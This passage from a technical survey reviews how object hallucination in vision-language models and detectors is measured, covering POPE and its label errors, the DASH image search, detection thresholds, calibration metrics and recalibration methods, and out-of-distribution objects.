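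This mattered little for older models. Non-claims make up only 1.3% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentions, and many of its other mentions are wrong. For the four newer models, the share is 4% to 5%, and real hallucinations are much rarer. If the rates Hsu and colleagues measured on their test set also hold for ordinary captions, roughly a third of the hallucinations CHAIR counts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are not claims. Training that model to stop hedging would improve its CHAIR score even if it hallucinated just as many objects.

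### Questions about absent objects

Li, Du and colleagues avoided the difficulty of interpreting captions by asking a model directly, "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. It has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

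- The random version picks any objects that the photograph lacks.
- The popular version picks the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- The adversarial version picks the objects that most often appear together with the ones in the photograph, such as skis for a picture with a snowboard.

InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li, Du and colleagues tested, said "yes" to 16% of the random absent objects, 31% of the popular ones and 45% of the adversarial ones. The increase is further evidence that models rely on which objects usually appear together. We calculated these rates from their reported accuracy and recall.

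POPE's main score is F1. Half of the questions are about objects in the picture, so a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67, or 67 out of 100. A model can therefore reach this score without being able to tell present objects from absent ones. One of the five models, MultiModal-GPT, always answered "yes", and LLaVA did so 95% to 99% of the time.

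Li, Du and colleagues present POPE as more stable than CHAIR. When they varied the wording of the request to LLaVA, CHAIR_i ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%, while POPE's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7. But a model that always answers "yes" scores only slightly lower, so the F1 scores had little room to vary. A better argument for POPE is that models' answers to its questions agree with their captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" when asked about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. However, a model may confirm an absent fork when asked about it but never mention one in a caption, so POPE measures how easily a question leads a model into a false report rather than what it reports unprompted, which CHAIR measures.

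A model's score on yes-or-no questions also depends on how we read its answers. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a shortcut that compares the model's raw numbers for the tokens "yes" and "no" instead of reading its written answer. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has several versions of each word, with and without a capital letter or a space in front. In 9,000 answers, the model never produced either of the two versions that the shortcut compares. On the adversarial questions, the shortcut turned 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers into "yes" and lowered its F1 from 82.2 to 76.1. Of the six papers on reducing hallucinations that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed, five claim gains smaller than this 6.1-point difference, and none states how it read the answers. The F1 scores that the six papers give for the unmodified model range from 73.5 to 82.1. Differences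 in numerical precision or wording may explain some of that range, so we can't tell whether any of the claimed gains are wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check every label and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Many of the wrong labels were on lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The "no" answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. The wrong ones mostly concerned objects that were hard to see, like a person behind glass. In the adversarial version, which asks about objects that are likely to be there, nearly 10% of the "no" answers were wrong or ambiguous, compared with under 2% in the random version.

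Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and compared 17 models on both the original and corrected labels. The table shows four of the models. The first three columns of percentages use the original labels, and the F1 scores are averages over the three versions.

| Model | Absent objects reported, random | Absent objects reported, adversarial | Present objects found | F1 and rank, original labels | F1 and rank, corrected labels |
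|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 4.0% | 24.1% | 93.5% | 90.1 (1st) | 91.3 (10th) |
| Ovis2-8B | 1.5% | 8.8% | 86.0% | 90.0 (2nd) | 94.1 (3rd) |
| Ovis2-4B | 1.6% | 9.7% | 86.3% | 89.9 (3rd) | 94.2 (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.8% | 7.5% | 83.1% | 88.7 (12th) | 94.1 (2nd) |

The original labels favoured models that readily answer "yes". InternVL2.5-78B often answered "no" when asked whether an image of a scooter contained a motorcycle, and POPE counted each "no" as a missed object. With the corrected labels, the share of present objects that the model found rose from 83% to 93%. The changes in rank look large partly because the scores are so close. Only 1.4 points separated the first model from the twelfth on the original labels, and the top three are nearly tied on the corrected ones.

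The relabelling also shows how much lookalikes contribute to hallucination. In the random version, correcting the labels raised the number of absent objects that InternVL2.5-26B reported as present from 60 to 111. At least 51 of those 111 must come from the roughly 140 objects whose label changed from "yes" to "no". The model therefore reported more than a third of the relabelled objects, most of which were lookalikes, as present, but only 4% of absent objects chosen at random. By the same calculation, InternVL2.5-78B reported at least 15% of the relabelled objects as present, compared with 0.8% of those chosen at random.

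When a model is good, errors in the labels can outnumber errors in its answers. *SpecLook* (2026), which describes a method for letting a model answer early when it seems reliable, reports 234 early answers that were wrong according to POPE's labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these are right, 41 are removed as ambiguous, and 56 are still wrong. Label errors would probably account for a smaller share of the apparent mistakes across all of a model's answers, because the early answers were the ones with the highest confidence under this method.

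### Searching for pictures that fool a model

POPE covers only 80 kinds of object in 500 photographs. *DASH* covers 380 kinds and searches ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures in which a particular model reports an object that isn't there.

For each object, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. One version of the search uses these descriptions directly. The other turns each of them into a picture with an image generator, then adjusts the generator's input to make the following quantity as small as possible:

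L = −log p(yes) − log(1 − p(object))

Here p(yes) is the probability that the vision-language model answers "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a gar in this image?" (a gar is a fish), and p(object) is the score that a separate object detector, OWLv2, gives to the same object. The first term shrinks as p(yes) rises. The second term keeps the generator from simply drawing the object. In one picture for the gar, p(yes) rose from 0.03 to 0.68 while the detector's score stayed at zero, so L fell from 3.5 to 0.4.

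The descriptions and generated pictures serve only as search queries. For each one, the pipeline retrieves 20 similar real images and keeps those in which the model reports the object but the detector's score is below 0.1. It then retrieves 50 more images similar to each one it kept and applies the same two tests. This second round separates a single odd picture from a type of picture that reliably misleads the model. Finally, the pipeline groups similar images.

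The search found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 groups for three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. Some of the errors have an obvious source. Models reported fireboats in pictures of water cannons, which fireboats often carry, and ptarmigans, which are mountain birds, in pictures of bare mountainsides. Other errors are hard to explain. For example, PaliGemma reported sausages in pictures of baobab trees and apples in pictures of colourful wellington boots. The most similar photographs in COCO and the larger Objects365 did not cause these errors, so a test built from those collections would have missed them. Rare objects caused far more of the errors than common ones.

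The number of images found, 950,000, depends on how long and how well the pipeline searched, so it doesn't measure how often the models err in normal use. The errors also depend on how the question is worded. Averaged over eleven wordings, PaliGemma repeated its false report for 72% of the images, but for only 31% when the question resembled those in its training.

The pipeline uses a detector to confirm that an object is absent, so some of its images might still contain the object. The researchers checked ten images for each of the 380 objects, all from the picture-based search for PaliGemma. Of these images, 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. Most of these errors came from a few kinds of object that the detector handles badly. For example, it does not count trucks and vans as cars. The researchers also examined 137 POPE questions on which PaliGemma had apparently reported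 an absent object. The object was present in 25.5% of them, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. By this check, the automatic search gave cleaner examples of hallucination than a test based on human labels, although POPE's figure is high partly because a good model makes few real errors on it.

From the results, the researchers built a smaller test called DASH-B. They took images that had also misled two stronger models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, and had two people confirm that the object was absent. This left 1,341 images for 70 kinds of object, to which they added a similar number of images that contain the object. Ovis2-8B reported about 5% of the absent objects in POPE but 55% of those in DASH-B. For PaliGemma2-3B, the figures were 3% and 59%. The best model they tested, GPT-4o-mini, reported 23% of the absent objects in DASH-B. Because the images were chosen for misleading two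 openly available models, DASH-B may be harder for similar models than for GPT-4o-mini.

### Boxes and thresholds

An object detector's hallucination rate also depends on the score threshold, which average precision does not take into account. Suppose 20 images contain 10 real objects in total, and a detector outputs 100 boxes. Ten boxes are correct and score 0.6 or higher. The other 90 lie on empty background and score between 0.1 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 keeps 20 of these false boxes, while a threshold of 0.1 keeps all 90. When the boxes are ranked by score, precision stays at 1 through the tenth box, where recall also reaches 1. The false boxes all rank lower, so average precision is 1.0, the best possible value, despite them.

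Someone using the detector sees only the boxes above the threshold:

| Threshold | Boxes reported | Recall | Precision | False positives per image | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

A perfect average precision means that some threshold separates the real objects from the false ones in this test. It does not help the user find that threshold or guarantee that the same threshold will work on other images.

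A person who has to respond to reported boxes needs to know the precision at the chosen threshold, but precision changes with how common the objects are. If we add 980 images that contain no such objects and the detector still produces one false box per image at a threshold of 0.5, there will be 1,000 false boxes and only ten correct ones. Precision falls from 33% to 1%, while the number of false positives per image stays at 1.0. The number of false positives per image is therefore more useful for predicting what will happen where the objects are rare, as long as the backgrounds are similar. It can also be used to calculate workload. A camera system that analyses ten images a second and produces one false positive per 1,000 images will generate 36 false positives an hour.

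Raising the threshold until the detector reports hardly anything easily improves either figure, so each should be reported with the recall at the same threshold. Both figures also include duplicates and badly placed boxes. To count only hallucinated objects, one has to either pick out the boxes on empty background, as Bolya and colleagues do, or check whether the detector reports objects known to be missing, as Kayhan and colleagues do with their score F_vv.

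A threshold that works for one detector may not suit another. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* that detection scores generally rank candidates and are not uniformly calibrated probabilities that an object is present. They add that when a detector searches for whatever a text names, rephrasing the name can change the score substantially. The counts above do not measure calibration error, which is the gap between the scores and how often the objects are actually present.

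### Current rates

On ordinary photographs, models now hallucinate far fewer objects than in 2023. InstructBLIP reported 45% of the absent objects in the adversarial version of POPE, and InternVL2.5-78B reported 7.5%. Hsu and colleagues provide a more recent comparison for free descriptions. They gave 2,000 random COCO photographs to each of five models, with the same request for a detailed description, and counted only mentions that claim an object is present:

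| Model | Share of claimed objects that were absent |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 5.7% |

The true improvement may be larger. Hsu and colleagues used only COCO's labels to decide what was in a picture, whereas CHAIR also counts objects that people mentioned in their captions. Of the objects they classed as hallucinated, CHAIR classed 92% the same way for LLaVA-1.5, but only 64% to 74% for the newer models. Some of the remaining objects are probably real but missing from COCO's labels.

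Rates from different studies are not comparable, even for one model. Ren, Gao and colleagues report a CHAIR_i of 13.8% for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photographs, about half of the 28.2% in the table. They test only LLaVA-1.5 and two other older models. Current figures are scarce because many papers about reducing hallucinations still test only older models, and an improvement on a model that hallucinates this much may not carry over to one that rarely does.

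The newest results for larger models come from other tests and are less encouraging. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports hallucination rates on questions about whether something exists in the image. The rate was 14.0% for GPT-5, 16.0% for GPT-5.1, 14.5% for GPT-5.2 and 22.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, so neither later GPT version improved on GPT-5. Among the smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than its predecessor Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 14.0% against 9.5%. All of these rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 questions. If so, the three GPT models differ by only a few answers.

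The remaining errors are most common when something in the picture suggests the absent object. GPT-5 still made such errors in *ORIC*. Lookalikes and the unusual web images in DASH-B caused much higher error rates in models from 2024 and early 2025, but it is unclear how much newer models have improved on either.

Models also have trouble keeping track of objects across several images. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.4% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 63.1%, while the average over 29 models was 36.1%.

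Leading models differ in how well they handle pictures that contradict common sense. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tests them with yes-or-no questions about counts, attributes and relations, so it covers errors closely related to hallucinated objects but not hallucinated objects themselves. GPT-5.4 answered 93% of the questions correctly for ordinary pictures and 64% for pictures that contradicted common sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88% and 90%, although its predecessor had a higher rate of existence errors than GPT-5.2 when the two were compared.

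## When a detector's score can be read as a probability

A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that the detection is correct if about 80% of all detections with that score are correct. A detector is calibrated if this holds at every score, and its scores can then be used to estimate the number of false alarms. For example, about ten of fifty boxes scored 0.8 will be false. However, Küppers (2023) concluded in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* that common detection models tend to be miscalibrated.

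### What the score is a probability of

For a classifier that scores a single label, calibration means that

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every s from 0 to 1,

where S is the score and Y is 1 if the image contains the object and 0 if it does not.

For a detector, someone first has to decide when a box is correct. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, require that

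P(M = 1 | score = p, label = y, box = r) = p,

where M is 1 if the detection matches an annotated object and 0 if it does not. This is a demanding condition because it includes the label and the box. A score of 0.8 has to mean 80% for dogs and for cars, for small boxes and large ones, and at the edge of the picture as well as in the middle.

The value of M depends on the IoU limit. In the street photograph from earlier, the box on half of the third pedestrian has an IoU of 0.33, so it is correct at a limit of 0.1 and wrong at 0.5. The same scores therefore can't be calibrated for both limits unless few boxes have an IoU between the two. *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) allows for degrees of correctness by replacing M with a number Z between 0 and 1, which can be any non-decreasing function of the overlap. If Z is the IoU, a score of 0.5 predicts an average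 IoU of 0.5.

Average IoU is less useful for catching hallucinated objects, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half of the boxes fit perfectly and the other half lie on bare pavement, or that every box is on a real person but badly placed. Classifying each box as correct or incorrect using a low IoU threshold separates these cases.

Calibration also depends on the score threshold and the removal of duplicates, because it is calculated only from the boxes that remain. It therefore describes a detector with particular settings on a particular kind of image.

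### Expected calibration error

Researchers estimate how far a model is from calibration by sorting its outputs into bins with similar scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Within each bin, they compare the average score with the share of outputs that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_j / N) × |share correct in bin j − average score in bin j|

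Suppose a detector gives 100 detections a score of 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and another 100 a score of 0.3, of which 30 are correct. The gaps between the score and the fraction correct are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The detector is overconfident at 0.9 and calibrated at 0.3.

For detectors, the share correct is the precision, and Küppers and colleagues call the result detection expected calibration error, or D-ECE. It can change a lot with the IoU limit. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, they measured 19.2% at a limit of 0.6 and 32.5% at 0.75, because the stricter limit counted fewer detections as correct while their scores stayed the same. A stricter limit can also reduce the error. *From Black-box to White-box* (Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues, 2021) reports that the error for RetinaNet's boxes for people, before duplicates were removed,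 fell from 23.1% at 0.6 to 8.5% at 0.75. The scores had been too low, so counting fewer boxes as correct brought the precision closer to them.

The score threshold matters just as much, because a detector produces so many low-scoring boxes that they can dominate the average. If the detector in the example also output 1,800 boxes scored 0.01, of which 1% were correct, its ECE would fall from 0.10 to 0.01, even though the boxes scored 0.9 would be just as overconfident. Researchers therefore usually discard boxes scored below 0.3. But Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, show that the choice of threshold can decide which model looks best calibrated. Of five detectors they compared on COCO, the one with the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 had the best at 0.7.

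Binning also causes problems, because overconfident and underconfident detections in the same bin cancel out, and moving the bin boundaries changes the result. Popordanoska and colleagues avoid boundaries by comparing each detection's score with an average of other detections' outcomes, giving the most weight to detections with the most similar scores.

### Calibration and ranking

A calibrated score does not always separate correct detections from false ones. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct detection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

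In the example, there are 100 correct detections and 100 wrong ones, which form 10,000 pairs. The correct detection scores higher in 70 × 70 = 4,900 pairs, and the two tie in 4,200. The AUROC is therefore (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000 = 0.70. Here is what happens if we give the same 200 detections other scores:

| Scores | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3, as above | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 instead of 0.9, the rest unchanged | 0 | 0.70 |
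| 0.5 for every detection | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 for every correct detection, 0.2 for every wrong one | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Lowering the 0.9 scores to 0.7 makes them perfectly calibrated but leaves the same 30 false boxes in the upper group. The user now knows that about 30 of these boxes are false, but not which ones. The scores in the last row are badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.3 removes every false box and keeps every correct one.

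Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so a correction that changes the scores but keeps their order doesn't affect it. In *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) prove that expected average precision is highest when detections are ranked by their true probability of being correct, assuming that each is right or wrong independently of the others.

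The actual values of the scores matter when another program calculates with them. A tracking program, for example, combines the scores from successive video frames to estimate whether an object exists. Küppers found that calibrating the detector first significantly improved the results.

### Errors that an average hides

Suppose a detector outputs 100 large boxes and 100 small ones, all scored 0.9. All of the large boxes are correct, but only 80 of the small ones are. Overall, 180 of 200 are correct, which is 90%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. If we calculate the error separately for each size, it is 0.1 in both groups, because the detector is underconfident about large boxes and overconfident about small ones.

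Küppers and colleagues looked for such differences by sorting detections by position and size as well as by score. When they ran the detector R-FCN on COCO, its calibration error grew towards the edges of the image. They point out that pedestrians who suddenly step into the road often appear at the edge. Schwaiger and colleagues found the same tendency in RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, and suggest that objects at the edge are harder to recognise because the frame cuts them off.

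Recalibrating a detector using only its scores can leave errors that depend on box size. For the detector SSD, at an IoU threshold of 0.75, this kind of recalibration reduced the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) from 19.7% to 1.3% when detections were binned by score alone. When they were also binned by box width and height, the error fell only from 19.5% to 10.8%. Recalibration that also used width and height reduced it to 4.7%. We can't compare the 10.8% directly with the 1.3%, because finer binning leaves fewer detections in each bin and makes the estimate noisier. But the 10.8% and 4.7% use the same bins, so more than half of the remaining error was due to box size.

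A bias by size also harms the ranking of boxes. In the example with 200 boxes, every score is the same, so the AUROC is 0.5. Changing the scores to 1.0 for large boxes and 0.8 for small ones raises the AUROC to 0.78, because 100 of the 180 correct boxes now score above all the false ones. Gilg and colleagues tried this kind of correction on the CenterNet detector. For each kind of object, they divided the boxes into three size groups and replaced each box's score with the precision of its size group and score bin. Average precision fell from 40.1 to 35.7, because giving all the boxes in a bin the same score erased the detector's ranking within that bin. When they interpolated between bins and put equal numbers of boxes in each, average precision rose to 40.4.

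Across nine detectors, average precision on COCO's main test set changed by −0.1 to +0.6 points. The two detectors that first propose regions and then classify them, including Faster R-CNN, did not improve. Size bias therefore lowers average precision only slightly. It could matter more for hallucinated objects, which have little effect on average precision, but Gilg and colleagues did not measure them.

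Removing duplicate boxes can also upset the calibration. Suppose nine boxes lie on one real person and a tenth lies on bare pavement, all scored 0.9. Nine out of ten are correct, so the scores are calibrated. Non-maximum suppression, which removes the duplicates, leaves one box on the person and one on the pavement, so only half are now correct. Schwaiger and colleagues measured this effect on boxes for people. At an IoU limit of 0.6, the D-ECE of Faster R-CNN rose from 4.6% to 9.4%, and the model became highly overconfident. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) also found that Faster R-CNN was underconfident before this kind of processing and overconfident after it.

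By contrast, RetinaNet's D-ECE fell slightly, from 23.1% to 20.9%. Its training gives less weight to examples that it already classifies well, which keeps its scores low. The remaining boxes were overconfident below a score of 0.5 and underconfident above it. When Schwaiger and colleagues recalibrated both detectors' scores before removing duplicates, the remaining boxes were miscalibrated again. Recalibration should therefore use the boxes that the user will see.

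### Repairing the scores

Most repairs leave the trained detector unchanged. Someone runs it on labelled images not used in training, records each detection's score and whether the detection was correct, and fits a function that converts the old scores into new ones. The simplest method, histogram binning, replaces each score with the precision of the detections in its bin. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, this would turn 0.9 into 0.7.

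Temperature scaling divides the network's raw number z by a constant T before converting it into a score. If the detector scores each label separately, a T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5. The software chooses the T that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. For a score p, the raw number is z = log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for 0.9 and −0.85 for 0.3. The best T in the example is about 2.1, which changes the scores to 0.74 and 0.40. This lowers the ECE only from 0.10 to 0.07, because a T large enough to correct the high scores also raises the low ones, which were already correct.

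Platt scaling adds a second constant:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

With a = 0.56 and b = −0.38, the scores of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.70 and 0.30, and the ECE is 0. Platt scaling can do this because b shifts all the raw numbers in the same direction, whereas temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

Isotonic regression does not assume a formula. It looks for the function that fits the outcomes best without ever giving a higher-scoring detection a lower new score:

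1. Put the detections in order of score and start with each one's outcome, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
2. Wherever a detection or group has a lower average than the one before it, merge the two and give both their common average.
3. Repeat until the averages never fall.

Suppose three equally large groups of detections, scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, are correct 40%, 60% and 50% of the time. Isotonic regression merges the last two, because accuracy falls as the score rises, and the new scores are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.55. It can correct calibration errors of almost any shape, but it needs more labelled detections than Platt scaling, and merging creates ties between detections that had different scores.

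Kuzucu and colleagues adapt both methods to detectors. They fit a separate function for each kind of object and leave out boxes that score below a threshold, because there are so many of these that they would dominate the fit. Since calibration changes the scores, they then choose a second threshold for deciding which boxes to report.

The alternative is to add a penalty for miscalibration during training. The detector then minimises

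L = L(detection) + λ × L(calibration),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In a simple version, L(calibration) is the average of |p − y|, where p is the score and y is 1 for a correct box and 0 for a wrong one. This does not actually reward calibration. For a group of boxes that are correct 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p. That comes to 0.42 at the calibrated score of 0.7 but only 0.30 at a score of 1, so the penalty pushes the scores up to 1. Popordanoska and colleagues show that the earlier penalties they examined do not reliably estimate calibration error. Theirs compares p with the average outcome at similar scores, so it would be zero at 0.7.

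### Comparing the repairs

*Bridging Precision and Confidence* (Munir, 2023) proposed the training penalty BPC and reported lower calibration error than strong alternatives. *Cal-DETR* (2023) made a similar claim for its own training method, including in a comparison with corrections made after training. Kuzucu and colleagues dispute this. They tested the methods on COCO with the detector D-DETR, keeping boxes scored above 0.3. The table also gives LaECE, a stricter measure under which each score should match the precision times the average IoU of the correct boxes, calculated separately for each kind of object.

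| Method | D-ECE | LaECE | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 12.8 | 13.2 | 44.1 |
| BPC, in training | 9.8 | 13.1 | 43.6 |
| Cal-DETR, in training | 8.7 | 12.9 | 44.4 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 | 43.7 |

The repairs that need little compute beat both training methods by a wide margin, but only on the measure they were fitted to. Fitting the scores to D-ECE made LaECE worse than it was with no repair. This is expected because the two measures define a calibrated score differently.

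Kuzucu and colleagues also explain why the earlier comparisons reached the opposite result. Those studies had fitted temperature scaling on photographs from a different collection than the one used for testing. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression that way, the D-ECE was 14.2, worse than with no calibration. The earlier studies had also trained the ordinary D-DETR too little on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. With larger images and four times as much training, its D-ECE fell from 13.8 to 2.9 without any calibration method, while Cal-DETR reached 4.0 under the same conditions.

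They then applied isotonic regression to 14 detectors, this time fitting each score to the IoU of its box. Calibration error fell from between 10.6 and 34.4 to between 6.7 and 8.9. For Grounding DINO, which reported many absent objects in *ORIC*, it fell from 13.8 to 7.7. The regression hardly changes which boxes rank highest, so a lower calibration error does not show that a detector hallucinates less.

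The repair is less dependable on different kinds of images. For D-DETR, it reduced the error from 18.5 to 10.0 on Cityscapes scenes with added fog. On a set of photographs from outside COCO, it raised the error from 16.4 to 17.2 but improved a second measure, which compares each box's score with its IoU. Objects unlike anything in the training data are a further problem.

Recalibrated scores also stop being calibrated when objects become rarer, because precision falls. For example, 70 of 100 boxes scored 0.7 might be correct in the data used for recalibration. If new data has the same number of objects but ten times as much background, and this raises the number of false boxes from 30 to 300, a box scored 0.7 has a 70 / 370, or 19%, probability of being correct.

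*Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) shows that a training penalty can make calibration worse. Zhang and Su trained YOLOv8-s to find people in infrared images taken from drones, where a person covers about 0.1% of the picture. They sorted the images into three groups by how well people stood out, and a penalty based on IoU raised the calibration error in all three. In the group where people stood out least, the error rose from 0.069 to 0.076. They attribute the increase to the use of IoU. If a person's box is 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a prediction of the same size that is off by two pixels horizontally and one vertically has an IoU of 22 / 74 = 0.30. The penalty treats this prediction as wrong and lowers its score, although the box is on a real person.

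Zhang and Su replaced IoU with a measure that depends on the distance between the boxes in pixels and their difference in size. For two boxes of equal size whose centres are d pixels apart, it is exp(−d / 15.6), which gives 0.87 in this case. Judged by the new measure, training with it produced lower error than training with the IoU penalty, and isotonic regression lowered the error further. The measure stays above 0.5 for equal-sized boxes whose centres are up to 10.8 pixels apart, so a box entirely beside a person 4 pixels wide can still count as mostly correct. This suits a search team that only needs to know roughly where to look, but it makes it harder to distinguish a badly placed box from one on empty ground.

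### Objects without a score

All these measures use only the boxes a detector reports. Suppose a street contains ten pedestrians and the detector reports one of them, with a score of 1. Its precision is 1 and its D-ECE is 0, although it has missed nine people. Küppers and colleagues explain that we cannot calibrate a detector for recall from its output alone, because a missed object has no score to adjust.

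Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, deal with this by treating every place without a box as a report with a score of 0. They call a detector "locally calibrated" if its reported scores are right, and "globally calibrated" if these zeros are right too. One of their measures adds up squared errors:

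QGC = Σ (1 − p)² over correct boxes + Σ p² over false boxes + number of missed objects

In the street photograph with five detections, the correct boxes score 0.95 and 0.75, the false ones score 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, and the detector misses one pedestrian. The correct boxes add 0.07 to QGC, the false boxes add 1.24 and the missed pedestrian adds 1, for a total of 2.31, where lower is better. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes two false boxes and lowers QGC to 1.79. Raising it to 0.9 removes the last false box but also the correct box that scored 0.75, so the detector misses a second pedestrian and QGC rises to 2.00.

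QGC counts missed objects, but it also measures how well the detector separates correct boxes from false ones, so it is no longer a pure measure of calibration. If a detector gives 100 boxes a score of 0.7 and 70 of them are correct, the scores are perfectly calibrated, yet QGC is 70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49 = 21.

*Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, by Oksuz (2023), in *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, keeps the two questions separate. This benchmark measures calibration with LaECE, which ignores missed objects, and accuracy with a score called LRP, which includes them:

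LRP = (false boxes + missed objects + placement errors of correct boxes) / (false boxes + missed objects + correct boxes)

Each placement error is between 0 and 1, and a lower LRP is better. Ignoring placement error, the street photograph's LRP is (3 + 1) / 6 = 0.67 with all five boxes, 2 / 4 = 0.50 at a threshold of 0.7, and 2 / 3 = 0.67 at 0.9. LRP can therefore help choose a threshold.

A well-calibrated detector can still miss many objects. Of the 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated, Co-DETR had the lowest calibration error. At its chosen thresholds, about 90% of its boxes were correct, but it missed 22.7% of the objects. Its scores don't indicate where those objects are. Oksuz's benchmark therefore also requires an uncertainty estimate for the whole image, so that a detector can pass a doubtful scene to a person even when none of its boxes is doubtful.

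## Objects unlike anything in the training data

Recalibration fits a detector's scores to labelled examples, so it can only correct the kinds of mistakes that occur in those examples. In use, a detector also processes images of objects outside the classes it has learned, called unknown or out-of-distribution objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a test for such objects, describes how a detector can either miss the object or give it one of the learned labels with a score above the threshold. If the picture contains nothing of the reported kind, that detection is a hallucinated object.

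### Why the label can be confident

Dhamija, Günther and colleagues described the problem early on in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020). They took detectors trained to recognize only the 20 kinds of object in Pascal VOC and ran them on pictures of other things, including elephants. Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet reported a cow with 0.77.

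The softmax formula can give a wrong label a high score when the right label isn't on the list. Suppose the raw numbers for a box on an elephant are 6 for "cow", 3 for "horse" and 1 for "background", with everything else too low to matter. The score for "cow" is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³ + e¹) = 403 / 426 = 0.95. The score is high because softmax compares "cow" only with the other labels on the list. If the list had included "elephant" and its raw number had been 9, the score for "cow" would have been 403 / 8,529 = 0.05.

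The background option is meant to cover everything that isn't on the list, but no collection of photographs can include examples of everything else. Dhamija and colleagues add that detectors of this type ignore the background score when deciding what to report, because it is often higher than the score for the correct label even on a real object. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) discarded every box for which "background" scored highest. Faster R-CNN's precision on street scenes rose from 61% to 76%, but its recall fell from 72% to 64%.

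RetinaNet scores each label separately, so all of its scores can be low at once. But for the label "cow", it learns only a boundary between cows and the other things in its training photographs. Anything on the cow side of that boundary gets a high score, even if it is far from every cow in the training data. Moving further from the boundary can raise the score, for example from 0.88 to 0.98 when the raw number rises from 2 to 4. YOLO detectors first estimate whether a region contains any object they know, but Dhamija and colleagues found that this estimate is also high for many objects they don't know.

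*Towards OWOD* (2021) explains that training photographs contain many unlabelled objects, which the detector learns to treat as background. A detector trained on street scenes, for example, has seen thousands of lampposts and learned not to report them. We can infer little from this about how it will respond to an animal it has never seen. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) criticises earlier tests for mixing unlabelled objects that appeared in training with objects that never did.

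One remedy is to add the label "unknown". *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) presents a detector that correctly gave this label to a goat, which Faster R-CNN had called a cow. But the new detector also sometimes hallucinated unknown objects where there was nothing.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

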